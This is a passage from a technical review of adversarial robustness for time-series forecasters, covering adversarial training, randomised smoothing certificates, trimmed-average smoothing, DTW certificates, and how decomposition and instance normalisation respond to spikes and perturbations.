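According to the abstract, the defences reduced RMSE by 72.41% for electricity and 94.81% for disks. These figures match the drop from the error on attacked inputs before training to the error on clean inputs after training. Comparing the error on attacked inputs before and after training gives a 67% reduction for electricity, while the disk figure barely changes.

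The disk result is hard to attribute to robustness alone, because the error on clean data also fell, by 82%. The original network may have been undertrained, and the attacked copies added many training examples. A control with the same amount of extra training on clean data would separate the two effects.

Krishan and colleagues also tried perturbing the gradients inside the network during training instead of the inputs. On the disk data, the version based on FGSM had an RMSE of at least 0.142. The undefended network had an RMSE of 0.124 under the weakest FGSM attack, so the defence made forecasts less accurate in that case.

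### A filter in front of the forecaster

The loss of clean accuracy is much larger in *Breaking Boundaries*, by Ilbert, Hoang and colleagues (2023). An LSTM predicted the hourly call volume at 100 mobile phone base stations in Milan from the readings 1, 2 and 24 hours earlier. The attacker could change a reading by 10% to 40% of its range. The tests varied how many of the three readings the attacker altered and the share of windows affected (20%, 50% or all).

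Ilbert and colleagues compared the ordinary forecaster with an adversarially trained one and with a combined defence. In the combined defence, a classifier flags windows that look altered, and a second network trained to remove perturbations cleans them before the ordinary forecaster uses them. The table gives the MSE with each change limited to 30% of the range.

| Altered windows | Altered readings | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Combined defence |
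|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0173 | 0.0509 | 0.0188 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.0212 | 0.0513 | 0.0251 |
| 20% | 3 | 0.0367 | 0.0523 | 0.0347 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.0272 | 0.0520 | 0.0312 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.0662 | 0.0544 | 0.0507 |
| All | 1 | 0.0372 | 0.0532 | 0.0395 |
| All | 3 | 0.1145 | 0.0579 | 0.0760 |

The adversarially trained forecaster is stable mainly because it has learned little. The data have an average standard deviation of 0.26, so always predicting the mean would give an MSE of about 0.07, not far above the forecaster's 0.0509 on clean inputs. It was trained with the same attack limit of 30% of the range, which is more than one standard deviation. An attack of that size would be expected to cause heavy shrinkage in the linear case, although here the training attack altered only some of the readings in most windows.

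This weak comparison also makes the combined defence look better than it is. The abstract reports an MSE up to 2.71 times lower than that of existing methods on clean data, but the ordinary forecaster was even more accurate. When the attacker altered one reading in each affected window, the ordinary forecaster had the lowest MSE in the table, even when every window was affected. The combined defence was best when the attacker altered all three readings in 20% or 50% of the windows.

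The classifier wrongly flagged 39% of clean windows, but MSE on clean data rose by only 9%, so the cleaning network evidently does little harm to normal windows. Another version, which sent flagged windows to the adversarially trained forecaster instead, had an MSE on clean data 35% above the ordinary forecaster's.

Ilbert and colleagues conclude that good enough detection and cleaning could end the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But they computed every attack using only the ordinary forecaster. They argue that this keeps the attack strong, because a model that trains against its own attacks becomes harder to attack. An attacker who knew about the defence could instead follow the gradient through the cleaning network and the forecaster together, with an added penalty for triggering the classifier. Until someone tests that attack, the results apply only to attackers who don't know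 about the defence.

### Training the attacker and the forecaster together

Liu and colleagues replaced PGD in the training loop with their probabilistic attack, which learns which series to alter and by how much. Training alternates between updating the attack to increase the expected squared distance between sampled forecasts and the true future, and updating the forecaster to give the true future a higher probability when it receives the altered input. Each is held fixed while the other is updated. Because it isn't known during training which series a real attacker will alter, or how many, the training attack may alter any of them, but at most five on average.

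They compared this min–max defence with two uses of random noise. Data augmentation trains the model on readings with random errors of about 10%. Randomised smoothing uses the same training and also averages the forecasts over many noisy copies of the input. The table gives the weighted quantile loss under the deterministic attack before the slash and under the probabilistic attack after it. κ is the number of altered series, and the attack may change each reading by up to half the largest past value.

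| Dataset and κ | No defence | Augmentation | Smoothing | Min–max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, clean | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.22 / 0.22 | 0.22 / 0.23 |
| Electricity, 1 | 0.34 / 0.44 | 0.29 / 0.59 | 0.28 / 0.59 | 0.30 / 0.49 |
| Electricity, 5 | 0.58 / 0.91 | 0.56 / 0.84 | 0.56 / 0.93 | 0.53 / 0.53 |
| Electricity, 9 | 0.83 / 1.03 | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.65 |
| Traffic, clean | 0.23 / 0.23 | 0.16 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.18 / 0.18 |
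| Traffic, 1 | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.17 / 0.19 |
| Traffic, 5 | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.27 / 0.30 | 0.26 / 0.30 | 0.17 / 0.19 |
| Traffic, 9 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.41 / 0.35 | 0.42 / 0.34 | 0.20 / 0.19 |
| Taxi, clean | 1.21 / 1.21 | 1.21 / 1.25 | 1.26 / 1.22 | 1.04 / 1.05 |
| Taxi, 1 | 1.32 / 1.46 | 1.35 / 1.35 | 1.35 / 1.35 | 1.12 / 1.15 |
| Taxi, 5 | 2.03 / 1.91 | 2.06 / 1.78 | 2.01 / 1.89 | 1.68 / 1.69 |
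| Taxi, 9 | 2.56 / 2.48 | 2.55 / 2.12 | 2.54 / 2.24 | 2.24 / 1.49 |
| Wikipedia, clean | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.09 / 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.23 / 0.24 |
| Wikipedia, 1 | 0.24 / 0.33 | 0.08 / 0.16 | 0.07 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.18 |
| Wikipedia, 5 | 0.43 / 0.53 | 0.35 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.17 | 0.17 / 0.13 |
| Wikipedia, 9 | 0.63 / 0.85 | 0.44 / 0.51 | 0.45 / 0.27 | 0.22 / 0.29 |

The min–max defence usually had the lowest loss when the attacker altered five or more series, but the noise methods often did as well or better when only one was altered. On clean data, the min–max model was more accurate than the undefended one on three of the four datasets, probably because training on perturbed inputs reduced overfitting. On the fourth, Wikipedia, its loss was about 40% higher.

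The probabilistic attack has the same form as the attacker used in training, so the deterministic attack is the better test of whether the protection extends to other attacks. The protection does extend to the deterministic attack on the traffic and Wikipedia datasets. On taxi rides, the deterministic attack on nine series multiplied the loss by 2.1 with or without the defence, so the min–max model was better only because its clean loss was lower. Under the probabilistic attack, the defence reduced the ratio of attacked to clean loss from 2.0 to 1.4. On electricity, the defence also lowered this ratio under the probabilistic attack, but raised it from 2.9 to 3.5 under the deterministic one.

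The choice of error measure can reverse the electricity result. Under the deterministic attack on nine series, the average percentage error of the point forecast was 125% with the min–max defence and 101% without it. The defended model also did worse on this measure when the attack altered three, five or seven series. The percentage error divides each miss by the true value, so it gives more weight than the quantile loss to misses when demand is low.

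The ranking also depends on the amount of noise. Liu and colleagues used 10% noise for the main comparison. With 30% noise, smoothing reduced the loss on the electricity data under the deterministic attack on nine series to 0.73, slightly below the min–max model's 0.75, but its loss on clean data rose from 0.22 to 0.31. The reported spreads in that test are also wide, about ±0.4 for both the defended and undefended models, so small differences in the table mean little.

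They don't specify in their experimental section whether they recomputed the attacks for each defended model. Some results suggest that they did. When one electricity series was altered, the probabilistic attack harmed the model trained with data augmentation more than the undefended one, which would be surprising if the changes had been computed against the undefended model.

### Large pretrained forecasters

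None of these studies applied adversarial training to a time-series foundation model. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2025 that earlier work on attacks against forecasters had mainly covered small models or narrow fields, and the same is true of work on adversarial training.

Computing time is one obstacle, because each PGD step needs about as much computation as an ordinary training step. A ten-step attack therefore multiplies the computation needed for training by roughly 11, and the 100 steps used for wind power multiply it by about 100. Adversarial fine-tuning of an existing model would need less computation than adversarial training from scratch.

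Choosing the budget may be harder. A pretrained model has to forecast both smooth and erratic series, and a limit that is harmless for one dataset could make the model ignore useful detail in another. Fine-tuning on the operator's own data would allow a budget that suits the sensors in use, but might weaken the model's forecasts for other series.

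## Can added random noise guarantee that a forecast stays stable?

Random noise can guarantee stability, but only against small changes to the input. An operator adds noise to many copies of the look-back window and combines the resulting forecasts. This gives a certificate, a proven limit on how far the combined forecast can move when the input changes by no more than a stated amount. The limit becomes weak when an attacker can alter every step of a long window. Adding noise during training can also help, but it gives no certificate. In *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022) tested both methods on DeepAR and found that training on noisy data usually protected it better than adding noise at forecast time.

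### Noise in training and noise at prediction time

Randomised training is the data augmentation described in the previous section. It adds random errors to the training data so that the model learns not to depend on exact readings. The trained model then forecasts as usual. Randomised smoothing adds the noise only at prediction time and leaves the model unchanged, so it works even when the operator can't retrain the model.

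For a linear forecaster with squared loss, input noise of standard deviation s raises the average loss by s² times the sum of the squared weights. Training on noise is therefore equivalent to training on clean data with a penalty on the squared weights, whereas adversarial training penalises their absolute values. The sum of squares is 0.24 for the earlier forecaster with 96 weights of size 0.05, and 1 for the one that repeats the last value. Training on noise thus favours spreading the weight over many readings, which helps against a single spike but not against small coordinated changes at every step.

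### Deriving the certificate

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for image classifiers. The same argument covers yes-or-no questions about a forecast, such as whether it is below a threshold.

Let p be the probability that the forecast is below the threshold for a window with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation s. An attacker then adds a perturbation of ℓ2 norm e to the window.

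1. The noisy windows form a round cloud centred on the original window. The attack moves the whole cloud by a distance e without changing its shape.
2. The windows that lead to a forecast below the threshold form a region that contains a share p of the original cloud. The certificate needs the smallest share of the moved cloud that such a region could contain.
3. The share falls most if the region consists of the windows that the move makes rarest. These lie farthest back along the direction of the move, so the worst region has a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction.
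4. For such a region, only the noise along that direction matters, and it has a normal distribution. The boundary lies s · Φ⁻¹(p) beyond the original centre, and s · Φ⁻¹(p) − e beyond the new one.

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so Φ(1.28) is about 0.9 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) about 1.28. Reversing the direction of the move gives the upper limit, so the new probability lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − e/s) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + e/s)

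The derivation uses nothing about the forecaster except p, so it applies to any architecture.

With p = 0.9, s = 0.5 and e = 0.25, the limits are Φ(0.78) and Φ(1.78), or about 0.78 and 0.96. A forecast that was below the threshold with 90% probability therefore stays below it with at least 78% probability under any attack within that budget.

### Why long windows weaken the guarantee

If the attacker changes each of 96 readings by 0.1, e is 0.1 × √96, or about 0.98. The lower limit then falls to about 0.25 and the upper limit rises above 0.999, which leaves almost no guarantee.

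The limit isn't too pessimistic, because a simple forecaster reaches it. For the linear forecaster with 96 weights of size 0.05, the noise gives the forecasts a standard deviation of 0.5 × 0.49, or 0.245. The worst change raises every forecast by 0.48, nearly two standard deviations. This reduces the share of forecasts below the original 90th percentile from 90% to 25%.

Smoothing doesn't protect this forecaster's average forecast. The noise averages zero, so the average forecast over many noisy copies of the input equals the original forecast, and the attack still moves it by 0.48. The certificate holds only because the noise widens the distribution of forecasts. Smoothing can stabilise the average only where the forecaster responds nonlinearly, for example where its output jumps sharply between similar windows.

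Stronger noise improves the limit but hides more of the signal. To get back to 0.78 when the attacker changes all 96 readings by 0.1, s would have to be 1.96, about twice the standard deviation of a standardised series. *RS-Reg* (Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024) cites the general rule that certified limits on the change per input shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. With Gaussian noise, the certified change per reading is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of readings.

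### A definition for probabilistic forecasts

Yoon and colleagues define robustness by pairing a change to the input with the change that the forecast ought to show. If T turns the original window x into the disturbed one, and U is the appropriate change to the forecast, they want

f(T(x)) ≈ U(f(x))

They apply this to two disturbances:

- An additive attack changes the readings within a budget. The forecast should stay the same, so U does nothing.
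- A shifted window contains one or more new observations, which may be false. U drops the forecasts for the steps that have passed, and the forecasts for the remaining steps should agree with those made before.

The 1-Wasserstein distance measures how closely two forecast distributions agree. It is the average gap between their corresponding quantiles, so if every quantile of a load forecast rises by 5 kW, the distance is 5 kW. A forecaster is ε–η robust at an input window if every disturbance smaller than η moves the forecast distribution at each future step by less than ε.

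Against additive attacks, their algorithm adds fresh noise to the whole window, samples one future path from the forecaster and repeats this n times. The n paths together form the smoothed forecast. For very small changes, Yoon and colleagues prove that the distance per unit of ℓ2 change is at most

(1/σ) · ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G(r))) dr

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, G(r) is the probability that the smoothed forecast is at most r, and φ is the standard normal density. If the smoothed forecast is normal with standard deviation τ, the integral equals τ and the limit is τ/σ. With τ = 0.3 and σ = 0.5, a change of 0.1 moves the quantiles by about 0.06 at most.

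A further result covers input changes of any size if extreme forecasts are rare enough for every possible input. Forecasts meet this condition if their mean and variance are bounded across all inputs. DeepAR rescales each window and reverses the scaling on its output, so a large enough input can produce a forecast of any size. An operator would have to cap DeepAR's forecasts to be sure that the guarantee applies.

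### Results on DeepAR

Yoon and colleagues attacked the forecast for either the first or the last future step, using the gradient method that Dang-Nhu and others developed for sampled forecasts. They measured the attack budget by relative changes, as in the original tests of that method. For the traffic and electricity data, which had 96-step windows, a budget of 1 allows a change of about 10% in every reading. They computed the attacks on each model's own sample paths, including those of the smoothed models, rather than reusing attacks made for the undefended model.

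The defences multiplied each reading by 1 plus random noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 in training and 0.5 in smoothing, except on the electricity data, where smoothing also used 0.1. The table gives the total absolute error divided by the total of the true values at the last step, averaged over ten runs. M4 is a set of daily series from a forecasting competition.

| Dataset and budget | No defence | Smoothing | Randomised training | Both |
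|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates, clean | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| Exchange rates, 0.4 | 0.111 | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| Exchange rates, 1.0 | 0.210 | 0.192 | 0.117 | 0.099 |
| M4, clean | 0.062 | 0.065 | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| M4, 0.4 | 0.162 | 0.141 | 0.074 | 0.075 |
| M4, 1.0 | 0.376 | 0.327 | 0.219 | 0.194 |
| Traffic, clean | 0.183 | 0.229 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| Traffic, 0.4 | 0.261 | 0.267 | 0.240 | 0.245 |
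| Traffic, 1.0 | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.378 | 0.348 |
| Electricity, clean | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Electricity, 0.4 | 0.196 | 0.195 | 0.158 | 0.157 |
| Electricity, 1.0 | 0.403 | 0.401 | 0.306 | 0.307 |

Randomised training provides most of the protection. On exchange rates, it almost cancels the effect of an attack with a budget of 0.4, while smoothing alone reduces the error by only a tenth. Adding smoothing to randomised training helps mainly against large attacks. At a budget of 1.4 on M4, randomised training alone raised the error from 0.442 to 0.493, and adding smoothing lowered it to 0.415.

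Smoothing had almost no effect on the electricity dataset, where the added noise was weakest. The linear example predicts this result if DeepAR responds almost linearly to noise of that size.

Smoothing did substantial harm to accuracy under weak attacks on the traffic data, although Yoon and colleagues say this harm may be slight. It raised the error on clean data for the first forecast step from 0.146 to 0.196, or 34%. It still increased the error at an attack budget of 0.2 and began to reduce it only at 0.4.

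Randomised training lowered the clean error over the full horizon on all three datasets for which it was reported. On electricity, for example, the error fell from 0.075 to 0.067. But randomised training raised the clean error for the first step on exchange rates (from 0.008 to 0.013) and on M4 (from 0.018 to 0.027). Tomorrow's exchange rate is usually very close to today's, and a model trained with 10% errors has learned not to rely on any single reading.

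The tests evaluate only point forecasts, so they could miss a loss of sharpness, where the forecast distribution becomes wider. Yoon and colleagues added noise to the training targets as well as the inputs, which trains a probabilistic model to predict more variation than the real data contain. Smoothing also tends to widen the forecast distribution. Measuring how often outcomes fall within the forecast intervals would show whether the intervals have become too wide.

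The certificate is also weak at the budgets where smoothing helped most. With noise of 0.5 and a budget of 1, it allows a probability of 0.9 to fall to 0.24. Yoon and colleagues give no certified limits for the DeepAR forecasts. Their proof also does not cover the relative noise used in their tests. It assumes the same noise for the original and attacked windows, but the program scales the noise by the readings it receives, so an attack changes the noise as well as the window. If all the readings are positive, the operator could satisfy the proof's assumption by adding noise of fixed size to their logarithms.

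### A false new reading

For the shifted window, Yoon and colleagues use a different algorithm. It adds noise to the new observation and to the forecasts the model feeds back into itself, but not to the original window. At each future step, it averages many forecasts and uses the average as input for the next step.

One test added a single observation, with a value between a tenth of the true value and ten times it, and measured how much the forecasts for the same future steps changed relative to the size of the original forecasts. When the added exchange rate was twice the true one, the forecasts changed by 15.0% without a defence, 10.1% with smoothing and 3.6% with randomised training. The corresponding figures for electricity were 8.8%, 8.7% and 3.7%.

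Smoothing made the forecasts less consistent when the new observation was correct. The change in the forecasts rose from 0.3% to 2.4% on exchange rates and from 1.7% to 4.4% on electricity.

A forecaster can also be consistent in this test without being accurate. Yoon and colleagues measure the size of the disturbance by how far the new observation lies from the model's own forecast, so a correct but surprising reading also counts as a disturbance. For example, a river-forecasting model that didn't change its forecast at the first sign of a storm would get a perfect score.

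### Several series at once

Liu and colleagues extended smoothing to forecasters of several series by adding noise to every reading of every series. Let G(r) be the probability that the forecasts for all d series are below their respective thresholds, with the thresholds collected in r. They prove that a change δ to the window alters this probability by at most

(√d / σ) · ‖δ‖

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the changes to all the readings in all the series.

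They point out that their theorem holds for changes of any size, unlike the main theorem of Yoon and colleagues, but a further result in the earlier paper also covers such changes. The new theorem's limit is often too loose to use. For ten series with σ = 0.5 and ‖δ‖ = 0.25, it is 1.58, but a probability can't change by more than 1. The certificate derived above also applies here, because "all ten forecasts are below their thresholds" is either true or false. It limits the change in probability to 0.20, whatever the number of series.

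The theorem also doesn't directly cover the smoothed forecasts tested in the previous section. It limits changes in the distribution that the forecasts are sampled from, but the published algorithm returns the average of those samples.

### Averages and trimmed averages

The certificate limits how often an extreme forecast can occur but not how extreme it can be. Suppose a forecaster predicts 10 kW for 99.9% of noisy windows and 10,000 kW for the rest. The average is about 20 kW. An attack with e/s = 0.5 could raise the share of extreme forecasts from 0.1% to 0.48% and the average to about 58 kW. The larger the extreme forecasts, the more the average could rise, with no upper limit.

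A guarantee for the average therefore requires upper and lower limits on the forecasts themselves. If they always lie between 0 and 100 MW and average 50 MW, the average is guaranteed to stay between 31 and 69 MW under the same attack, which is a loose guarantee. A guarantee for the median doesn't require such limits, because the certificate applies to the median directly. Under this attack, the median stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the clean smoothed forecast.

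In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues (2024) use a trimmed average as a compromise between the ordinary average and the median. They sort the n outputs, remove a share α from each end and average the rest. With α = 0 this is the ordinary average, and as α approaches one half it becomes the median.

Suppose the operator accepts any forecast within a chosen range, and each of n noisy copies gives an acceptable forecast with probability q. The method removes the highest αn and lowest αn forecasts and averages the rest. If at most αn forecasts are unacceptable, all the remaining ones are within the range, and so is their average. The probability of having at most αn unacceptable forecasts is therefore a lower bound on the probability that the average is acceptable.

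With 50 copies and q = 0.9, this probability is 0.94 for α = 0.15 and 0.99 for α = 0.2. Without trimming, it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, because a single unacceptable forecast might make the average unacceptable. The trimmed share must be somewhat larger than the expected share of unacceptable forecasts. In this example, α must be at least 0.136 for the guarantee to be better than that of a single noisy forecast.

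An attack lowers q, so the operator has to base the amount of trimming on the value of q under attack. If q falls from 0.9 to 0.78, as in the first worked example, the guaranteed probability of an acceptable result is only about 0.46 with α = 0.2. Removing 15 of the 50 forecasts from each end raises it to about 0.94. Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues tested the method on synthetic functions and on estimating a camera's position from an image, not on forecasting.

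### Accuracy, sharp changes and cost

A stable forecast can still be wrong. One that is 20% too high on clean data can stay 20% too high under attack, so the operator has to measure the smoothed forecaster's clean error separately.

Smoothing can also blur sharp changes. Suppose a pump draws 10 kW when the water in a tank is above 1 metre and nothing otherwise, and the forecaster has learned this rule. If the level is 1.2 metres and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, only 66% of the noisy copies are above 1 metre. The average forecast is then 6.6 kW instead of 10 kW. The median is still 10 kW, but it is certified only against changes in level of up to 0.2 metres, the distance to the switching point.

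*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) divides the possible outputs into groups and computes a trimmed average of each group. For the pump, this could keep the forecasts of 0 and 10 kW separate instead of averaging them into a value that never occurs.

Trimming the forecasts doesn't remove an outlier from the input. If the window contains a false spike of 5 standard deviations, every noisy copy contains it too. With s = 0.5, e/s is 10, which is too large for the certificate to give a useful limit.

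How well smoothing works also depends on how well the original model handles noise. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), classifiers usually need training on noisy data for smoothing to work well, but this training takes extra computing time and lowers accuracy on clean data. In the DeepAR results, however, randomised training often improved forecasts on clean data.

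The main weakness of smoothing is computing time, according to *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024). A point forecaster must run once for each noisy copy of the input window. DeepAR already needs many sample paths, so its extra work is mostly reprocessing the window for each path.

A certificate usually needs more copies than the forecast does, because the operator has to estimate p from samples. Even if all 100 forecasts are below the threshold, the operator can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.933. With s = 0.5, this certifies that the median stays below the threshold for changes of up to 0.75. If all the forecasts agree, 1,000 copies raise this limit to 1.23 and 10,000 to 1.60, so a hundredfold increase in computation only about doubles the certified change.

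### Distortions in time

The ℓ2 norm is a poor measure of some realistic disturbances. If a logger's clock is one step off, the values may be correct, but their ℓ2 distance from the true window can be large. Dynamic time warping (DTW) aligns two series by stretching or compressing them in time before measuring their difference, so a small delay adds little to the distance.

In *Fortifying Time Series*, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) give what they describe as the first certificate for this distance, though for anomaly detectors rather than forecasters. They smooth the detector's score by taking a percentile over noisy copies of the input instead of the average, because anomaly scores usually have no upper limit. They also remove noise from each copy before it reaches the detector. The certificate still holds because it applies to any function of the noisy input, so the operator of a fixed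 forecaster could do the same.

The method first computes an ordinary ℓ2 limit r and then converts it to a DTW limit. For each reading, it finds the highest and lowest values within a few steps on either side and takes the larger of the reading's distances to them. Let R be the ℓ2 norm of these distances and M the largest one. The certified DTW distance is

√(M² + r² − R²) − M if r > R, and 0 otherwise

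If all 96 readings have a distance of 0.1 and r is 1.2, the certified DTW distance is 0.6. A more volatile series with distances of 0.2 has an R of 1.96 and no guarantee. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues report F1 scores up to 18.7% higher under DTW attacks than those of detectors certified for ordinary norms.

The same percentile argument could limit the change in a single forecast value, but a forecast shouldn't always stay fixed when the window moves in time. If every reading arrives an hour late, the daily peak in the window also appears an hour late, and a forecaster that follows the pattern will predict the next peak an hour late. An anomaly detector should ignore such a delay, but under Yoon and colleagues' definition, certifying a forecaster would require first stating how its forecast should change.

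## Do decomposition, normalisation and other design choices help?

A forecaster's structure can make it less sensitive to spikes and noise, but the measured gains are mostly modest, and none of the designs below has a proven limit on how far an attacker can move the forecast. Their main attraction is that splitting or rescaling the input window takes almost no computing time, whereas adversarial training multiplies the computing time needed for training and randomised smoothing multiplies the time needed for forecasting.

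### Moving-average decomposition

Decomposition separates a slow trend from the faster movements around it, so a model can treat them differently. DLinear and two transformers, Autoformer and FEDformer, compute the trend with a moving average, which replaces each reading with the mean of the readings around it. DLinear does this once, usually with a 25-step average. Autoformer repeats the split after each main block of the network and adds up the trends. FEDformer combines averages of several lengths.

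Suppose a series is flat at zero and a faulty sensor records a single value of 10 in the middle of the window. A 25-step moving average includes the spike in 25 of its values, so the trend rises by 10/25 = 0.4 for 25 steps. The other 9.6 stays in the remainder at the spike's step. Averaging spreads the spike out without reducing its total, since 25 × 0.4 is still 10. A layer that gives every step of the trend the same weight therefore responds to the spike as strongly as if it were applied to the raw series.

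A spike in the last reading distorts the trend more than one in the middle. There are no later readings to average, so the usual code repeats the last one 12 times. The final average then includes the false value 13 times, which raises the trend at that point by 5.2 instead of 0.4. The increases over the last 13 steps total 36.4, compared with 10 for a spike in the middle.

A median filter takes the middle value of the 25 instead of the mean. On the flat series, the trend stays unchanged even if 12 of the 25 readings are false. The whole spike then goes into the remainder, so the forecaster still has to clip or ignore extreme remainders. With the usual padding, which repeats the last reading, a false reading at the last step makes up 13 of the 25 values, and the trend jumps by the full 10. Taking the median of only the 13 unpadded readings avoids this.

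A median also removes real peaks that last only a few steps. In *Contrastive Time Series Forecasting with Anomalies*, Ekstrand, Taghiyarrenani and Nowaczyk (2025) propose training the forecaster to distinguish brief anomalies from those with lasting effects, instead of suppressing every spike.

### Why DLinear is still a linear map

Let A be the matrix that computes the moving average, so that the trend is Ax and the remainder is x − Ax. DLinear applies one set of weights U to the trend and another set V to the remainder. Leaving out the constant terms, its forecast is

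ŷ = U·Ax + V·(x − Ax) = [V + (U − V)·A]·x

The bracket is a single matrix, so DLinear still computes a weighted sum of the original readings. If U and V are equal, the moving average cancels and DLinear becomes an ordinary linear layer. DLinear can therefore represent any linear forecaster, including very sensitive ones. An attacker who can change each reading by ε can still move the forecast by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the combined weights.

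Discarding the remainder would not help much either. If the earlier forecaster with 96 weights of size 0.05 received only the trend, and its 38 negative weights belonged to the oldest readings, an attack with a limit of 0.1 could still move the forecast by up to 0.42, compared with 0.48 before. The best attack keeps the same sign over long stretches, and a moving average lets such changes through, so the averaging weakens it only around the point where the weights change sign. Meanwhile, a spike of 5 in the last reading would move the forecast by 0.91 instead of 0.25, because the padding repeats the final value.

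### RobustSTL

Wen, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *RobustSTL*, designed a decomposition that tolerates outliers and still follows sudden changes of level. It writes each reading as trend plus season plus remainder, where the remainder contains both noise and spikes. For a season of T steps, it works as follows:

1. A bilateral filter removes noise. It averages each reading with its neighbours, giving more weight to those that are close in time and similar in value. A reading of 10 among zeros has no similar neighbours, so the filter leaves it in place and it hardly affects the readings around it.
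2. The method subtracts from each filtered reading the one a full season earlier, which removes most of the seasonal pattern. It then looks for the trend τ that best explains these differences g, by minimising Σ|gₜ − (τₜ − τₜ₋ₜₛ)| + λ₁·Σ|∇τₜ| + λ₂·Σ|∇²τₜ|, where ts stands for the season length T. Here ∇τ is the change in the trend from one step to the next, and ∇²τ is the change in that change.
3. With the trend removed, the method estimates the season at each step from readings around the same point in earlier seasons. It again gives more weight to readings that are close in time and similar in value.
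4. It moves the average of the seasonal part into the trend, so that the seasonal part sums to zero over each season. It then repeats all the steps until the results settle.

The absolute values in the second step determine whether a jump becomes part of the trend. Wen and colleagues' synthetic test used a season of 50 steps, with λ₁ = 10 and λ₂ = 0.5. A permanent rise of 10 makes 50 consecutive differences 10 too high. Leaving it out of the trend gives a loss of 50 × 10 = 500, while including it gives 10 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so the trend jumps. A one-step spike of 10 changes only two differences, its own and the one a season later. Ignoring it gives a loss of 20, while following it up and down gives 10 × 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 220, so the trend stays flat.

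The same calculation applies at the forecast origin. If the level rose by 10 only *m* steps before the end of the record, leaving the rise out of the trend adds 10*m* to the loss, so the trend follows the rise only once it has lasted more than 11 steps. The trend therefore picks up a real change late, and it also picks up a false change that lasts more than 11 steps.

The third step is called non-local because it uses a neighbourhood of readings from each earlier season instead of a single reading. If yesterday's peak came half an hour earlier than today's, the method can still match the two. The paper's description says the method compares the earlier readings with the current one, which would let the season shift in time, but in the printed formula it compares them with the centre of their own neighbourhood. Either way, the seasonal estimate is an average of earlier values, so a false current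 reading can't push it outside their range.

Wen and colleagues tested the method on a square wave with small shifts in timing, ten changes of level, 14 spikes and dips, and Gaussian noise. The table gives the MSE between the estimated and true components. STL, the classic method, uses repeated local regressions. TBATS and STR are later alternatives.

| Method | Trend | Season |
|---|---|---|
| RobustSTL | 0.053 | 0.027 |
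| TBATS | 0.315 | 0.184 |
| STL | 0.950 | 0.192 |
| STR | 1.676 | 0.847 |

The test series contains the very features that RobustSTL was designed to handle, so a large advantage is unsurprising. On two real series, shop turnover and file exchanges in a computer cluster, the true components are unknown, so the comparison is visual. Wen and colleagues didn't test the decomposition with a forecaster or under attack. The bilateral filter also uses readings from before and after each time step, and at the forecast origin the later ones don't exist yet.

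### How decomposing forecasters fare under disturbance

Whether a forecaster uses decomposition is a poor predictor of how it will respond to faults. In the structured-fault tests of Zhao and colleagues, the average degradation ratios of four models that split off a trend were 23 for FEDformer, 48 for Autoformer, 197 for DLinear and 264 for TimeMixer. The ratio was 106 for repeating the last value and 1.07 for the LSTM, which has no decomposition.

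The same models also respond differently to outliers in the training data. When Tan and colleagues added spikes at 1% of training steps, Autoformer's MSE rose from 0.094 to 0.180, while DLinear's fell from 0.039 to 0.021 and TimeMixer's from 0.021 to 0.018. The falls probably occurred because the spikes inflated the standard deviation used for scaling, as with N-BEATS, but scaling can't explain why Autoformer's error nearly doubled. *Compact transformer variants for synthetic time series forecasting* (Forootani and Khosravi, 2026) reports 1,500 experiments on variants of Autoformer, Informer and PatchTST. The standard PatchTST, which doesn't rely on decomposition, did best on both clean and noisy series.

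### Instance normalisation

A forecaster trained when a city used 500 MW may do badly once the city uses 700 MW. Instance normalisation addresses this by rescaling each window separately. In the common form, RevIN, the program computes the window's mean μ and standard deviation σ and replaces each reading x with (x − μ)/σ. It then makes a forecast from the rescaled window, multiplies the forecast by σ and adds μ. A small trainable layer adjusts the rescaled values. According to *NoRIN* (2026), nearly all modern forecasters use this method, including PatchTST and iTransformer.

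The weakness is that false readings change μ and σ, and therefore every other normalised input. In a 96-step window with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, adding a spike of 7.5 to a reading near zero raises the mean by only 0.08, but it raises the standard deviation to √(1 + 7.5²/96), or about 1.26. Dividing by 1.26 shrinks every other reading by about a fifth, so the network receives a flatter daily pattern than the real one.

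A lasting false shift does more damage. If the last 24 of the 96 readings are too high by 4, the mean rises from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation from 1 to 2. Normalisation then halves the variation in the correct readings before they reach the network. Even if the network predicts no departure from the average, the forecast is 1 instead of 0.

For a linear forecaster, the shrinking cancels out, because the last step multiplies by the same σ:

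σ · Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − μ)/σ + μ = Σ wᵢxᵢ + (1 − Σ wᵢ)·μ

σ remains only if the layer also adds a constant *b*, which becomes an extra term *b*σ. In nonlinear networks such as transformers, σ does not cancel in this way, because shrinking a pattern to four-fifths of its size may not shrink the response by the same factor.

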